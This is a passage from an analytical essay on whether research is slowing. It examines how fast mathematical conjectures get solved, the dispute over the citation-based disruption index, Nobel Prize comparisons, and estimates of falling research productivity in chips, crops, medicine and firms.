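Bergal warns that the study uses remembered conjectures to represent all conjectures. People may remember an old conjecture more readily if someone eventually solved it, which would leave too few unsolved old problems on the list and make the estimated half-life too short. People may also remember very recent solutions better than slightly older ones. But a conjecture may be famous because it was hard to solve, which would make the estimated half-life too long for ordinary conjectures. Bergal adds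 that the last hundred years of the curve are based on few data points.

Conjectures solved quickly may be missing for a similar reason, since few people have heard of a question that someone answered after three years. Hisano and Sornette found signs of this gap in their list. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2 per cent a year, young conjectures should outnumber old ones by a predictable margin, but the list had too few with waiting times from a few years to a few decades. When they removed all waiting times under 20 years, the rest fit their prediction much better.

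The 2020 update may also have missed some solutions, which would make the half-life too long. Sempere, a forecaster who examined the AI Impacts data, found no conjecture on the list with a proof dated between 2014 and 2020, and called this odd. Kang and colleagues list four notable conjectures that mathematicians proved in those years, including the sensitivity conjecture, which had been open for 27 years when Hao Huang proved it in 2019. However, the AI Impacts list may not have contained these four.

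### Do old problems last longer?

If the hazard is constant, a problem's age gives no information about how much longer it will last. Lipton contrasts this with an argument that age does give information. If you come across a problem at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 75 per cent chance that you are not in the last quarter of that lifetime, in which case the problem will last at least another third of its current age. A 300-year-old problem would therefore have a 75 per cent chance of lasting at least another century, compared with 55 per cent under a constant hazard of 0.6 per cent a year.

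Few people come across a problem at a random moment, and Lipton himself learned of P versus NP within months of its statement. But there is a simpler reason to expect older open problems to have a lower chance of being solved in a given year: the easy ones tend to be solved first, which leaves the harder ones.

*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) sets up a test of a similar rule. Laplace's rule gives a conjecture that has been open for n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of being solved in the next year, which is 4.5 per cent after 20 years and 0.3 per cent after 300. Sempere compiled 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022 and calculated how many solutions the rule would predict. For comparison, the last column applies the constant hazard from the AI Impacts study to the same conjectures.

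| Years from the start | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Constant hazard of 0.6%, expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 to 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 to 24 | 6 |
| 10 | 23 to 40 | 12 |

The two forecasts differ enough for the number of solutions to favour one of them. The test also avoids the bias of memory, because Sempere chose the conjectures before anyone knew which would be resolved. However, later counts will not measure human work alone, because AI has contributed to results such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Fortune (2026) reported in July. One new method can also solve several related conjectures, so the 206 conjectures are not independent tests.

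### Hilbert's problems, the Millennium Prize and Erdős

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the coming century. He too chose them before knowing the outcomes, but not all of the outcomes are clear-cut. Max Dehn answered the third problem almost at once, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the answer to the tenth in 1970. The sixth is to give an axiomatic treatment of physics, and mathematicians could disagree indefinitely about whether anyone has done so.

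A common tally has about nine of the problems fully settled and another nine settled in part or under some interpretations. Counting only the fully settled problems gives an average hazard of about 0.4 per cent a year from 1900 to 2025, and counting all eighteen gives 1.2 per cent. The AI Impacts figure lies between these estimates, but that supports it only weakly, because the estimate can triple depending on how one interprets the problems.

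The Clay Mathematics Institute stated its seven Millennium Prize problems more precisely in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each solution. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Kang and colleagues date from 1904 to Grigori Perelman's proof in 2002. A hazard of 0.6 per cent a year predicts just under one solution from seven problems in 25 years. That closely matches the result, but the same hazard gives a 35 per cent chance of no solution and a 25 per cent chance of two or more. Seven problems are too few to distinguish it from a hazard half or twice as high.

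The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left a much longer list. He posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Noga Alon of Princeton University has solved dozens of them. In Kang and colleagues' table, a conjecture that Erdős posed with Paul Turán in 1936 took 39 years to prove, and one that he posed with Peter Cameron in 1988 took 15. His unit distance conjecture of 1946 stayed open for 80 years, until an OpenAI model found a counterexample.

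The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online catalogue of more than a thousand Erdős problems. Signpost News reports that roughly 660 are still open, so at least a third have been solved. A hazard of 0.6 per cent a year would predict 26 per cent after fifty years. The comparison is rough because the problems differ in age and AI systems solved some of them, but it fits the suspicion that famous conjectures are harder than most.

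Some of these problems may have stayed open because hardly anyone worked on them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Signpost News that most of the Erdős problems AI had solved had received little earlier scrutiny. A commenter on Sempere's post asked whether mathematicians had really tried to square the circle every year between antiquity and 1882. All the hazard rates above are per calendar year, so a year in which nobody attempted a problem counts the same as a year in which hundreds did.

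## Citations and expert judgements of importance

Some researchers have tried to weigh discoveries by importance instead of counting them, by studying how later papers cite them or by asking scientists to compare them. Their results often suggest that the average discovery is less important than it used to be. If so, the exponential growth in the number of papers would overstate the growth of knowledge.

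### The disruption index

The number of citations a paper receives shows how often later researchers used it, but not whether it replaced earlier work or built on it. The consolidation–disruption index, or CD index, is meant to distinguish the two. It relies on the assumption that researchers who cite a discovery stop citing the older work if the discovery made it obsolete, but keep citing it if the discovery extended it.

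To score a paper, one takes every later paper that cites it or any of its references, usually within five years, and calculates:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The score runs from −1, when every later paper cites the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when every later paper cites the paper but none of its references.

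Suppose paper X has two references, P and Q, and ten later papers cite at least one of the three. Five cite only X, two cite X and P, and three cite P or Q but not X, so X scores (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The other rows of the table show how the score changes when the database has gaps or when P becomes more popular, although X stays the same.

| Case | F | B | R | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
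| Database misses one later paper's citation of P | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Database has no references for X | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Twenty more papers cite P but not X | 5 | 2 | 23 | 0.1 |

*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021; final version in *Nature*, 2023) scored about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. It gives two Nobel Prize-winning papers as examples. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced rival models, scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on a method for calculating electronic structure, which rests on established theorems, scores −0.22.

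The average score fell in every field. In the social sciences it dropped from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and in the physical sciences it dropped from 0.36 to 0 over the same period. The average for computer and communications patents fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. Most of the fall came early in each series.

However, the yearly number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant. If only these works count as results, the discovery rate was steady and the total grew linearly, while a rising number of other papers lowered the average disruptiveness. Research productivity would still have fallen, because research effort grew.

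Park and colleagues also found that verbs such as "produce" and "determine" in titles gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". The number of different words divided by the total number of words fell by more than three-quarters in paper titles. This ratio tends to fall as a body of text grows, because common words repeat, so the change in verbs is probably more informative.

### Papers with no recorded references

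A paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, as in the third row of the table. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score in the data from the *Nature* study. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published histograms, but they still counted towards the averages. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

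These papers make up only about 4 per cent of the total, but they can have a large effect in the early years, when the literature was much smaller. Suppose that 30 per cent of early papers have no recorded references and score 1, while the rest average 0.05. The overall average is then 0.335. If better record-keeping later reduces the share to 2 per cent, the average falls to 0.069, even though the research has not changed.

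Citation records improved over time. In the data behind *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), the share of papers without references fell from 86.7 per cent in 1945 to 31.4 per cent in 2022. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

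Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that this check was a better test of the critics' database than of their own. The critics drew the papers from the open database SciSciNet, whereas the original study relied mainly on the Web of Science, which is not openly available. Of the 100 papers, 48 are also in the Web of Science, which lists references for 45 of them. SciSciNet also includes many editorials, obituaries and book reviews, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides, which never had references. Such material fell from 40 per cent of the sample in 1945 to 8 per cent in 2010.

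Their stronger argument is that a decline remains after they apply the critics' own adjustment for missing references. The adjusted score for papers fell by 0.082 from 1945 to 2010, and the score for patents fell by 0.155 from 1980 to 2010. *Nature* published the critics' comment and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critics' university, VUB in Brussels, announced that almost all of the decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that a large decline remains.

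These statements conflict less than they seem to. The raw scores fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so the adjusted fall of 0.082 is only around a fifth as large. The comparison is rough, because the adjusted figure covers all fields together and the model also adjusts for other changes in citation. With more than 20 million papers, even a small fall can be statistically significant. For patents, about half of the raw decline remains after adjustment.

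Park and colleagues consider the remaining fall large because a change of that size would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile, and because it nearly equals the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131). But most papers score close to zero, so a small change can move a paper past a large share of the others. Nobel-winning papers also average only 0.131 on a scale that runs to 1, which suggests that the index is a poor guide to importance.

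The dispute over the Web of Science is unsettled. The Economist reports that Holst claims to have reconstructed how the original study used it, and that Funk says the reconstruction was done improperly. According to VUB, the critics' correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Missing citations can also distort comparisons between countries. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (Rutzer, Filimonovic and colleagues, 2026) examines the surprising result that US inventors appear less disruptive than inventors in Europe and East Asia. American patent records omit many links to foreign patents, which raises foreign inventors' scores, much as in the second row of the table. When the researchers added citations from patent offices around the world, the United States moved ahead of every major European country, and Asia's lead shrank.

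### Longer reference lists

Even with complete records, scores can fall because researchers cite more papers than they used to. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, rearranged the formula to show the effect:

CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

The numerator always lies between −1 and 1. The ratio in the denominator has no upper limit, and it rises as reference lists lengthen and more papers cite X's references without citing X, which pushes the score towards zero. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. In one of their examples, two papers differ only in how often others cite a single reference. The paper whose reference is cited at a rate typical of the 1980s scores 0.69, and the one whose reference is cited at a rate typical of the 2000s scores 0.45.

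Petersen and colleagues allowed for longer reference lists and found that the trend in disruptiveness across 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 was no larger than noise, with a slight rise after 2005. Wu, Wu and colleagues object in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) that these years come after the steepest part of the decline, and that the sample leaves out papers with fewer than ten references, which may exclude some disruptive work. The test is good evidence against a large recent decline, but it has little bearing on the decades after 1945.

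It is also unclear how much to correct for longer reference lists. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) discusses this problem for the claim that large teams do less disruptive work. If large teams cite more papers because of how they do research, adjusting for the length of their reference lists removes part of the effect of team size. The same may apply to change over time. Researchers may cite more papers partly because they have more earlier work to build on, which is a real change in research.

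*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) defends the index on different grounds. It argues that a paper's score depends mainly on whether the paper displaces its most-cited reference and on how heavily others cite that reference compared with the paper itself, and that the number of references no longer matters once the calculation includes both.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) suggests a simpler remedy, which is to look only at whether the score is positive or negative, because R affects the score's size but not its sign. By this test, the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020. But longer reference lists also make a paper that cites X more likely to cite P or Q as well, which moves it from F to B. Papers with missing references also still count as positive unless they are removed first.

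### Other signs of declining disruption

Wu and colleagues, three of whom wrote the *Nature* study, collected 105 studies of the trend, most of which report a decline. Many use the same few databases and similar indices, so their results are not all independent. The more useful studies don't rely on citations. A study of the text of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others report declines in how often new firms displace established ones, in the design of cars and phones, and in recordings of Brazilian forró music.

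Some of these measures may share a weakness with the CD index. In the study of phones, each of the four companies' most disruptive products were its earliest. An early phone has few predecessors in the database to resemble, much as an old paper may have no recorded references.

Disruption rose in AI research after 2014 and in fetal surgery, both young or fast-changing fields, even as it fell in most others. Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical error would not produce such differences. The declines in most fields were similar, and Park and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that researchers had used up the easy discoveries, since different fields would probably run out at different times. But an error affecting a whole database would also produce similar declines.

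Even a perfect measure of disruption would not measure progress. Newig, Rose and colleagues argue in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* that science advances mostly by adding to earlier knowledge. Relativity, for instance, kept Newton's mechanics as a special case. They cite an analysis of 761 major breakthroughs, nearly all of which built on earlier work instead of overturning it. If researchers in a field kept overturning one another's results, the field would score highly on the CD index even though they were learning very little.

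### Comparing Nobel Prize discoveries

Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen surveyed scientists for their 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. Each decade's score was the share of comparisons that its discoveries won against those of other decades. Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery to the year it was made, not the year of the prize.

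Physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged. The scores then fell, apart from a partial recovery in the 1960s. In chemistry and in physiology or medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century did slightly better than earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing its most important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate, despite an enormous increase in people and money.

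In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, the AI researcher François Chollet uses Nielsen's approach as evidence of how fast science as a whole advances. He argues that if scientific output were growing exponentially, each period should contain more total importance than the one before. But the survey measures something narrower, because the Nobel committees award only one prize per field each year. They honour about as many discoveries from one decade as from the next, so pairwise comparisons can't show whether one decade produced more discoveries than another.

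Some of the difference might still show up in quality. The best ten of a hundred discoveries should be better, on average, than the best ten of twenty, if both sets come from the same range of quality and the committee chooses well. Nearly level scores are therefore evidence against a large rise in the number of great discoveries, though the strength of that evidence depends on how well the committees choose.

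Recent work is especially hard to judge. The physics comparison stops at the 1980s because too few later discoveries had won prizes. Older discoveries have also had more time to prove useful. A physicist who rates the 1932 discovery of the neutron knows that it led to nuclear power, but the consequences of a discovery from the 1980s may not have appeared yet.

The wait between a discovery and its prize has lengthened. Park and colleagues mention this as a possible sign that recent work is not as good as earlier work, but the wait would also lengthen if good discoveries arrived faster than a committee with one prize a year could honour them.

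### Large fields and established papers

A new idea may also receive less attention because its field is large. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field publishes many papers a year, already famous papers receive a disproportionate share of citations, and the list of most-cited papers changes little from year to year. New papers are then unlikely to become well known by spreading gradually from reader to reader.

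Chu and Evans attribute this to limits on attention. Someone who faces a thousand new papers can't weigh each on its merits, so researchers and reviewers rely on work that is already well known. Park and colleagues similarly found that a growing share of citations goes to the most-cited 1 per cent of papers.

This makes citations a worse measure of quality over time, since the same idea would collect fewer of them in a larger field. Crowding can also slow discovery itself. If nobody notices a good idea, nobody builds on it, and the field advances less than it could have. Adding researchers then yields less new knowledge per person, even if they are as able as before and equally good discoveries remain to be made.

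### The burden of knowledge

Researchers must learn much of what others already know before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones examined the consequences in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, new researchers can train for longer or learn a narrower part of their field. Those who specialize need colleagues who know the other parts, so they work in larger teams.

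Jones found all three changes among American inventors. Over time, they received their first patent at an older age, worked in larger teams and became less likely to switch technical fields. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists this growing need for prior knowledge among the barriers to research productivity.

Suppose one generation starts research at 25 and a later one at 31, and both retire at 65. The later researchers have 34 working years instead of 40, so at the same yearly output they produce 15 per cent less over a career. Their narrower training can further reduce what each achieves alone. None of this requires any loss of ability, and the later researchers know at least as much as the earlier ones when they begin.

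A decline in ability might also delay people's first inventions, but it would not readily explain why they specialise more. Having more to learn explains all three changes. Other causes probably also contributed. Competition for jobs can lengthen training, expensive equipment can require larger teams, and laboratories may now list inventors or authors they would once have left out.

It is less clear that the burden of knowledge makes discoveries less disruptive. Park and colleagues found that a larger stock of earlier papers in a field was associated with more disruptive papers, but a larger stock of earlier patents was associated with less disruptive patents. They think the difference may depend on how much of the stock researchers use. Over time, papers and patents cited older and less varied work, and a larger share of their citations were self-citations.

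### Importance per paper and per year

Most of the reported fall in the disruptiveness of papers is probably an artifact of measurement, since little of it remains after the critics' adjustment, and longer reference lists may explain some of the rest. The evidence of a real decline is better for patents, where more of the fall remains and some text-based measures also show it. The Nobel comparisons support a real decline in physics since the 1930s, but not in chemistry or medicine.

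The rate of discovery could have held steady or risen while average disruption fell, depending on how disruptive a paper must be to count. Taking the signs of the CD scores at face value, the share of disruptive papers fell by about 60 per cent between 1965 and 2020. At the post-war growth rate, the literature grew about fifteenfold over those 55 years, so the number of disruptive papers published each year would have risen roughly sixfold. By the stricter standard of Park and colleagues, which counts only the highest scores, the yearly number barely changed between 1945 and 2010. But papers with missing references receive the maximum score, which makes this count less reliable.

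## Research effort compared with results

Counts of papers or prizes don't measure the work that went into them, so economists calculate research productivity. The best-known calculations are by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, whose Moore's Law example appeared earlier. In the final version of their paper, from 2020, they reported the same pattern of rising effort and falling research productivity across several industries, products and firms.

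Most of their critics accept that research spending has grown and that economic growth has not sped up to match. They disagree about whether researchers now find fewer ideas for the same effort or each idea now adds less to growth.

### From spending to effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker to get the number of "effective researchers", so that a rise in pay doesn't look like a rise in effort. For example, if an industry's annual research spending rises from $10 million to $1.8 billion over several decades while that wage rises from $10,000 to $100,000, spending grows 180-fold but the number of effective researchers grows only 18-fold, from 1,000 to 18,000. Spending on equipment also gets converted into researchers this way.

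This comparison might mislead when applied to a whole country. Suppose an economy has 10 products, each with 100 researchers who improve it by 2 per cent a year. Later it has 100 products, each still with 100 researchers and 2 per cent growth. Total research effort has risen tenfold while growth has stayed the same, so research productivity seems to have fallen by 90 per cent, even though each team is as productive as before.

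Some growth theorists proposed this explanation for the national figures. Bloom and colleagues tested it by comparing the research effort on individual products with the results for those same products. If the theorists were right, research productivity should have stayed constant for each product.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Results per unit of research effort fell in almost every case. The crop figures below count only research on better seeds, and the medical figures measure effort by the number of scientific publications on a disease.

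| Case | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3% |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1% |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 3.4% |
| Heart disease | 5-fold | 5-fold | 3.7% |
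| Breast cancer | 6-fold | 8-fold | 6.8% |
| All cancers | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.6% |

For chips, the estimated fall in research productivity ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold for the industry as a whole, depending on which companies one includes and how much of a conglomerate's research one assigns to semiconductors. When Bloom and colleagues used the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity from 1975 to 2011 instead of the number of transistors, they found a fall of between 5-fold and 13-fold.

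The crop results vary more. Corn research productivity fell by a larger factor than effort rose, so the growth rate of yields must have dropped by more than half. Cotton yields grew nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, which offset much of the rise in effort. When Bloom and colleagues also counted research on crop protection, such as pesticides, they found that cotton research productivity rose by 1.3 per cent a year. For corn, the same change reduced the fall in productivity from 52-fold to 12-fold.

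In medicine, they measured results in years of life saved, which they calculated from the share of deaths a disease causes, the years its victims would otherwise have had left, and the yearly decline in its death rate. When they measured effort by publications, research productivity for cancer as a whole rose until the mid-1980s and then began to fall. Publications are an awkward measure of effort because the studies in earlier sections counted them as results. If researchers divide the same work among more papers, effort will appear to grow. When they used clinical trials, a narrower measure of effort, productivity fell more, by about 5-fold for all cancers, 23-fold for breast cancer and 25-fold for heart disease.

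Bloom and colleagues then looked at companies listed on the stock market, using sales growth to measure the results of research. Among 469 firms with three decades of data, effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Among 149 firms with four decades of data, research productivity fell 40-fold. These samples contain only firms that survived for decades, and such firms often grow quickly while small and slow down as they age, even if ideas are no harder to find. The figures for firms are therefore weaker evidence than those for chips or crops. In US census data on manufacturers, research productivity fell more slowly, by 7.8 per cent a year, or about 6 per cent when Bloom and colleagues counted scientists directly instead of dividing budgets by wages.

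### Why β differs between chips and the economy

For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5.1 per cent a year, more slowly than for chips. But β, which measures how quickly discoveries become harder as technology improves, is far higher for the economy. If λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers find twice as much, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β). Its yearly percentage fall is then β times the growth rate of the technology, which gives

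β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of the technology

| Case | Growth of the technology | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| US economy | about 1.5% | 5.1% | a little over 3 |
| Soybean yields, seed research only | about 1% | 7.3% | about 7 |
| Soybean yields, with crop protection | about 1% | 4.4% | about 4 |

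The values for chips and the economy come from Bloom and colleagues. The soybean values are approximate because they combine Bloom and colleagues' figures for the fall in research productivity with a rounded growth rate. The medical cases have no comparable β because their results are in years of life instead of percentage growth.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Research productivity therefore fell by only about 13 per cent, on average, with each doubling. In the wider economy, technology takes more than forty years to double at its recent rate, and research productivity halves every 13 years or so. It therefore falls to roughly a tenth of its starting level during a single doubling.

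So the difficulty of discovery rose more per doubling in the economy than in chips, but it rose more per year in chips because chips went through so many more doublings. Bloom and colleagues suggest that where β is low, extra research produces a lot of progress, so it is worth expanding research quickly, and that expansion drives research productivity down.

Part of the difference also comes from the choice of scale. Halving the width of transistors quadruples the number that fit on a flat chip, so if we measure chip technology by how narrow a transistor is, its growth rate is about 17.5 per cent a year instead of 35. The productivity of the same research still falls by 6.8 per cent a year, but β is now 0.4. A β of 0.2 for chips and 3 for the economy therefore does not mean that chip research is fifteen times easier in any absolute sense. The value of β still matters for arguments about automated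 research, because in the simple model growth accelerates under full automation of research only if β is below 1.

### Which unit of output to use

Scott Alexander attended a conference on these findings and described the debate in his Slate Star Codex post *Is Science Slowing Down?*. Many participants thought it unfair to compare the percentage growth of transistors with the absolute number of researchers. The numbers of transistors and researchers both rise exponentially when plotted in absolute terms, and both lines are flat when plotted as yearly percentage growth. On either plot, research productivity does not seem to have fallen.

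Webb replied that a discovery typically shrinks transistors by some percentage. If a new material makes them 5 per cent smaller in one dimension, about 5 per cent more fit on the chip, whether it held a hundred or a million before. Percentage growth therefore measures the number of discoveries, and dividing it by the number of researchers gives discoveries per researcher.

This argument works well for chips, but some ideas don't raise output in proportion to its existing level. A fertiliser might add the same weight of grain to a poor field as to a rich one. Comparing two percentage growth rates shows that effort had to keep growing by nearly 7 per cent a year for the number of transistors to keep growing by 35 per cent. Bloom and colleagues claim the same thing, so the comparison doesn't support the view that research productivity was constant.

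The choice of unit also matters less outside the chip industry, the only main case in which a different unit turns the decline in results per researcher into a huge rise. Philippon found that total factor productivity in the United States has risen by about the same absolute amount each year since 1947. Research effort multiplied over that period, so each researcher contributed less in both absolute and percentage terms. In medicine, the decline appears in years of life saved, which is an absolute measure.

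Equitable Growth adds that a given innovation now improves people's well-being less because they are so much richer. That may be true, but Bloom and colleagues measured growth, not how much it benefits people.

Alexander accepted the finding but thought nobody should be surprised by it. The American economy grew by about 2 per cent a year around 1930, and by his estimate the number of researchers has since risen 25-fold. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, it would now be 50 per cent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned around $50 million in 2018. He also imagined ten founders of psychology making ten discoveries, each worth a page in a textbook. Few people would expect today's hundred thousand experimental psychologists to make a hundred thousand such discoveries.

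These examples make it very unlikely that a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth. Influential growth models of the early 1990s assumed they could, so the finding was important to economists even if it looked obvious to outsiders.

### Whether the figures overstate research effort

Some spending may be unrelated to the result that Bloom and colleagues measured. For instance, chip companies also do research to make chips use less power. But this would account for the whole eighteenfold fall only if about 94 per cent of the effort counted in 2014 were irrelevant and none of the 1971 effort were.

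Errors in the early figures could matter more, because omitting research from the 1971 figures would exaggerate the later rise. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including older companies, such as Fairchild, that no longer exist. For crops, they measured yield per acre instead of yield per farmer, since tractors can raise a farmer's output without better seeds. They also considered whether farmers had moved onto worse land, which would hide improvements in the seeds. To explain the results, the land would have had to deteriorate at an implausible and accelerating rate, and the area planted with some crops had shrunk.

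They also make a more general argument about measurement errors. In their cases, research effort typically grows by 5 to 7 per cent a year, so it doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to stay constant, the true growth rate of results would have to double just as often. A growth rate that started at 2 per cent and doubled every 13 years would reach 64 per cent after 65 years. If official statistics always understate growth by one percentage point, correcting them hardly changes the decline in research productivity.

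The blog Nintil raises a different problem with the chip figures. When Bloom and colleagues used Intel's research alone, research productivity fell 347-fold, so Intel strongly influences the industry's decline. Nintil suggests that some companies may have become worse at research while ideas were no harder to find. The headline figure of 18 does not come from the Intel calculation, which is also flawed because it compares the growth of a company that was still small in 1971 with the progress of an entire industry. But Nintil's suggestion could plausibly explain some of the decline, and the industry total can't rule it out.

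### Whether productivity growth measures ideas

The whole-economy figure depends on total factor productivity. According to Shkliarevsky (2022), in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, the researcher Alexey Guzey objects that total factor productivity should never be used to measure innovation. Productivity growth also reflects regulation, trade and errors in the statistics. Guzey adds that a few selected industries can't show a general trend, and concludes that nobody really knows whether research productivity is falling.

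He has a strong case against the figure for the whole economy. His case is weaker against transistor counts and crop yields, which measure specific technologies directly. The selection of industries is still a problem, because long records exist mainly for old technologies. Research productivity might still be rising in a younger field, as it did in cancer research until the 1980s.

Bloom and colleagues also compare American growth mostly with American research, although American companies use ideas from all over the world. If foreign research has grown faster than American research, research productivity has fallen even more than they estimate. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund studied the question in China and Germany, and Shkliarevsky reports that most of the literature now treats the decline as global. But Chinese firms could grow for decades by adopting technology that already existed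 elsewhere. If their growth slows as they catch up, measured research productivity will fall even if new ideas are no harder to find.

### Ideas that no longer turn into growth

Research spending takes at least two steps to produce economic growth. Researchers must find an idea, and a firm must then use it to produce more with the same resources. Bloom and colleagues compare research spending with economic growth, so their method can't show at which step the decline occurs. An essay in Asterisk proposes that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

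*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately examines the link between research and ideas and the link between ideas and growth, using patents to represent ideas. It covers all US firms that patented over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and a given percentage increase in research went with at least as large a percentage increase in patents as before. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth unrelated to their patents declined.

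In a simplified case, a firm's productivity grows by 3 per cent a year, with 1 point linked to its patents and 2 points to everything else. Later the firm does twice as much research and obtains twice as many patents. The patents still account for 1 point, but everything else now adds only half a point, so productivity grows by 1.5 per cent. Growth has halved while research effort has doubled, so research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, even though the firm obtains as many patents per researcher as before.

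If this describes the economy, adding researchers would not remove the main obstacle to growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reaches this conclusion about AI, which some hope will act as an army of researchers.

But the result depends on what a patent contains. The average patent seems to have become less disruptive, so firms could be obtaining more patents per researcher by patenting smaller ideas. The steady relationship between patents and growth is some evidence against this, but it holds between percentage growth rates. If a 10 per cent increase in patents always goes with the same productivity gain, a firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to achieve it, and a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more. Each additional patent can therefore contribute less while the relationship stays constant. I don't think Fort and colleagues have refuted Bloom and colleagues, because patents may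 have become easier to obtain while large improvements have become harder.

Studies of manufacturing also disagree. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used US census data from 1976 to 2018 and found that a given percentage increase in a firm's research raised its productivity more in later years than in earlier ones. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated the same kind of relationship for firms and industries and found that it had weakened. Because research spending had risen, they attribute the slowdown in manufacturing to lower research productivity.

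Ando and colleagues infer that research becomes obsolete sooner, which would explain why total growth stagnated even though each firm's research yielded more. They also find evidence that competition between technologies has intensified. Suppose a firm's accumulated research is worth $100 million. If a tenth of it becomes obsolete each year, the firm must spend $10 million a year to maintain that value, and if a fifth does, it must spend $20 million. Research spending can thus double without any net gain in useful knowledge, even though no firm could afford to stop.

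The two studies can't both be right about how the effect of research on a firm's productivity has changed, unless differences in samples or methods explain the gap. For now, the claim that ideas are harder to find has much less support from the evidence on firms than from the evidence on chips and crops. Castellacci and colleagues note that critics have also challenged the alternative explanations, including the claim that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce.

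### Three causes of the same decline

Even where research productivity has clearly fallen, the trend alone doesn't show why. Researchers may have found the easiest results first. They may duplicate one another's work more often as their numbers grow. Or institutions may have become worse, for example because scientists spend more time applying for grants. The burden of knowledge, discussed in the previous section, would have a similar effect to the loss of easy results, since both grow with what people already know.

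The idea production function can represent all three causes if we add a factor θ (theta) for how well institutions turn effort into results:

research productivity = θ · L^(λ−1) · A^(−β)

In yearly percentage changes, this becomes

change in research productivity = change in θ − (1−λ) × growth of L − β × growth of A

For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, research effort grew at about the same rate, and the number of transistors grew by 35 per cent a year. Several combinations fit these figures exactly.

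| Assumed cause | Yearly change in θ | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest results taken first | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Duplication | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse institutions | −6.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Half duplication, half harder results | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

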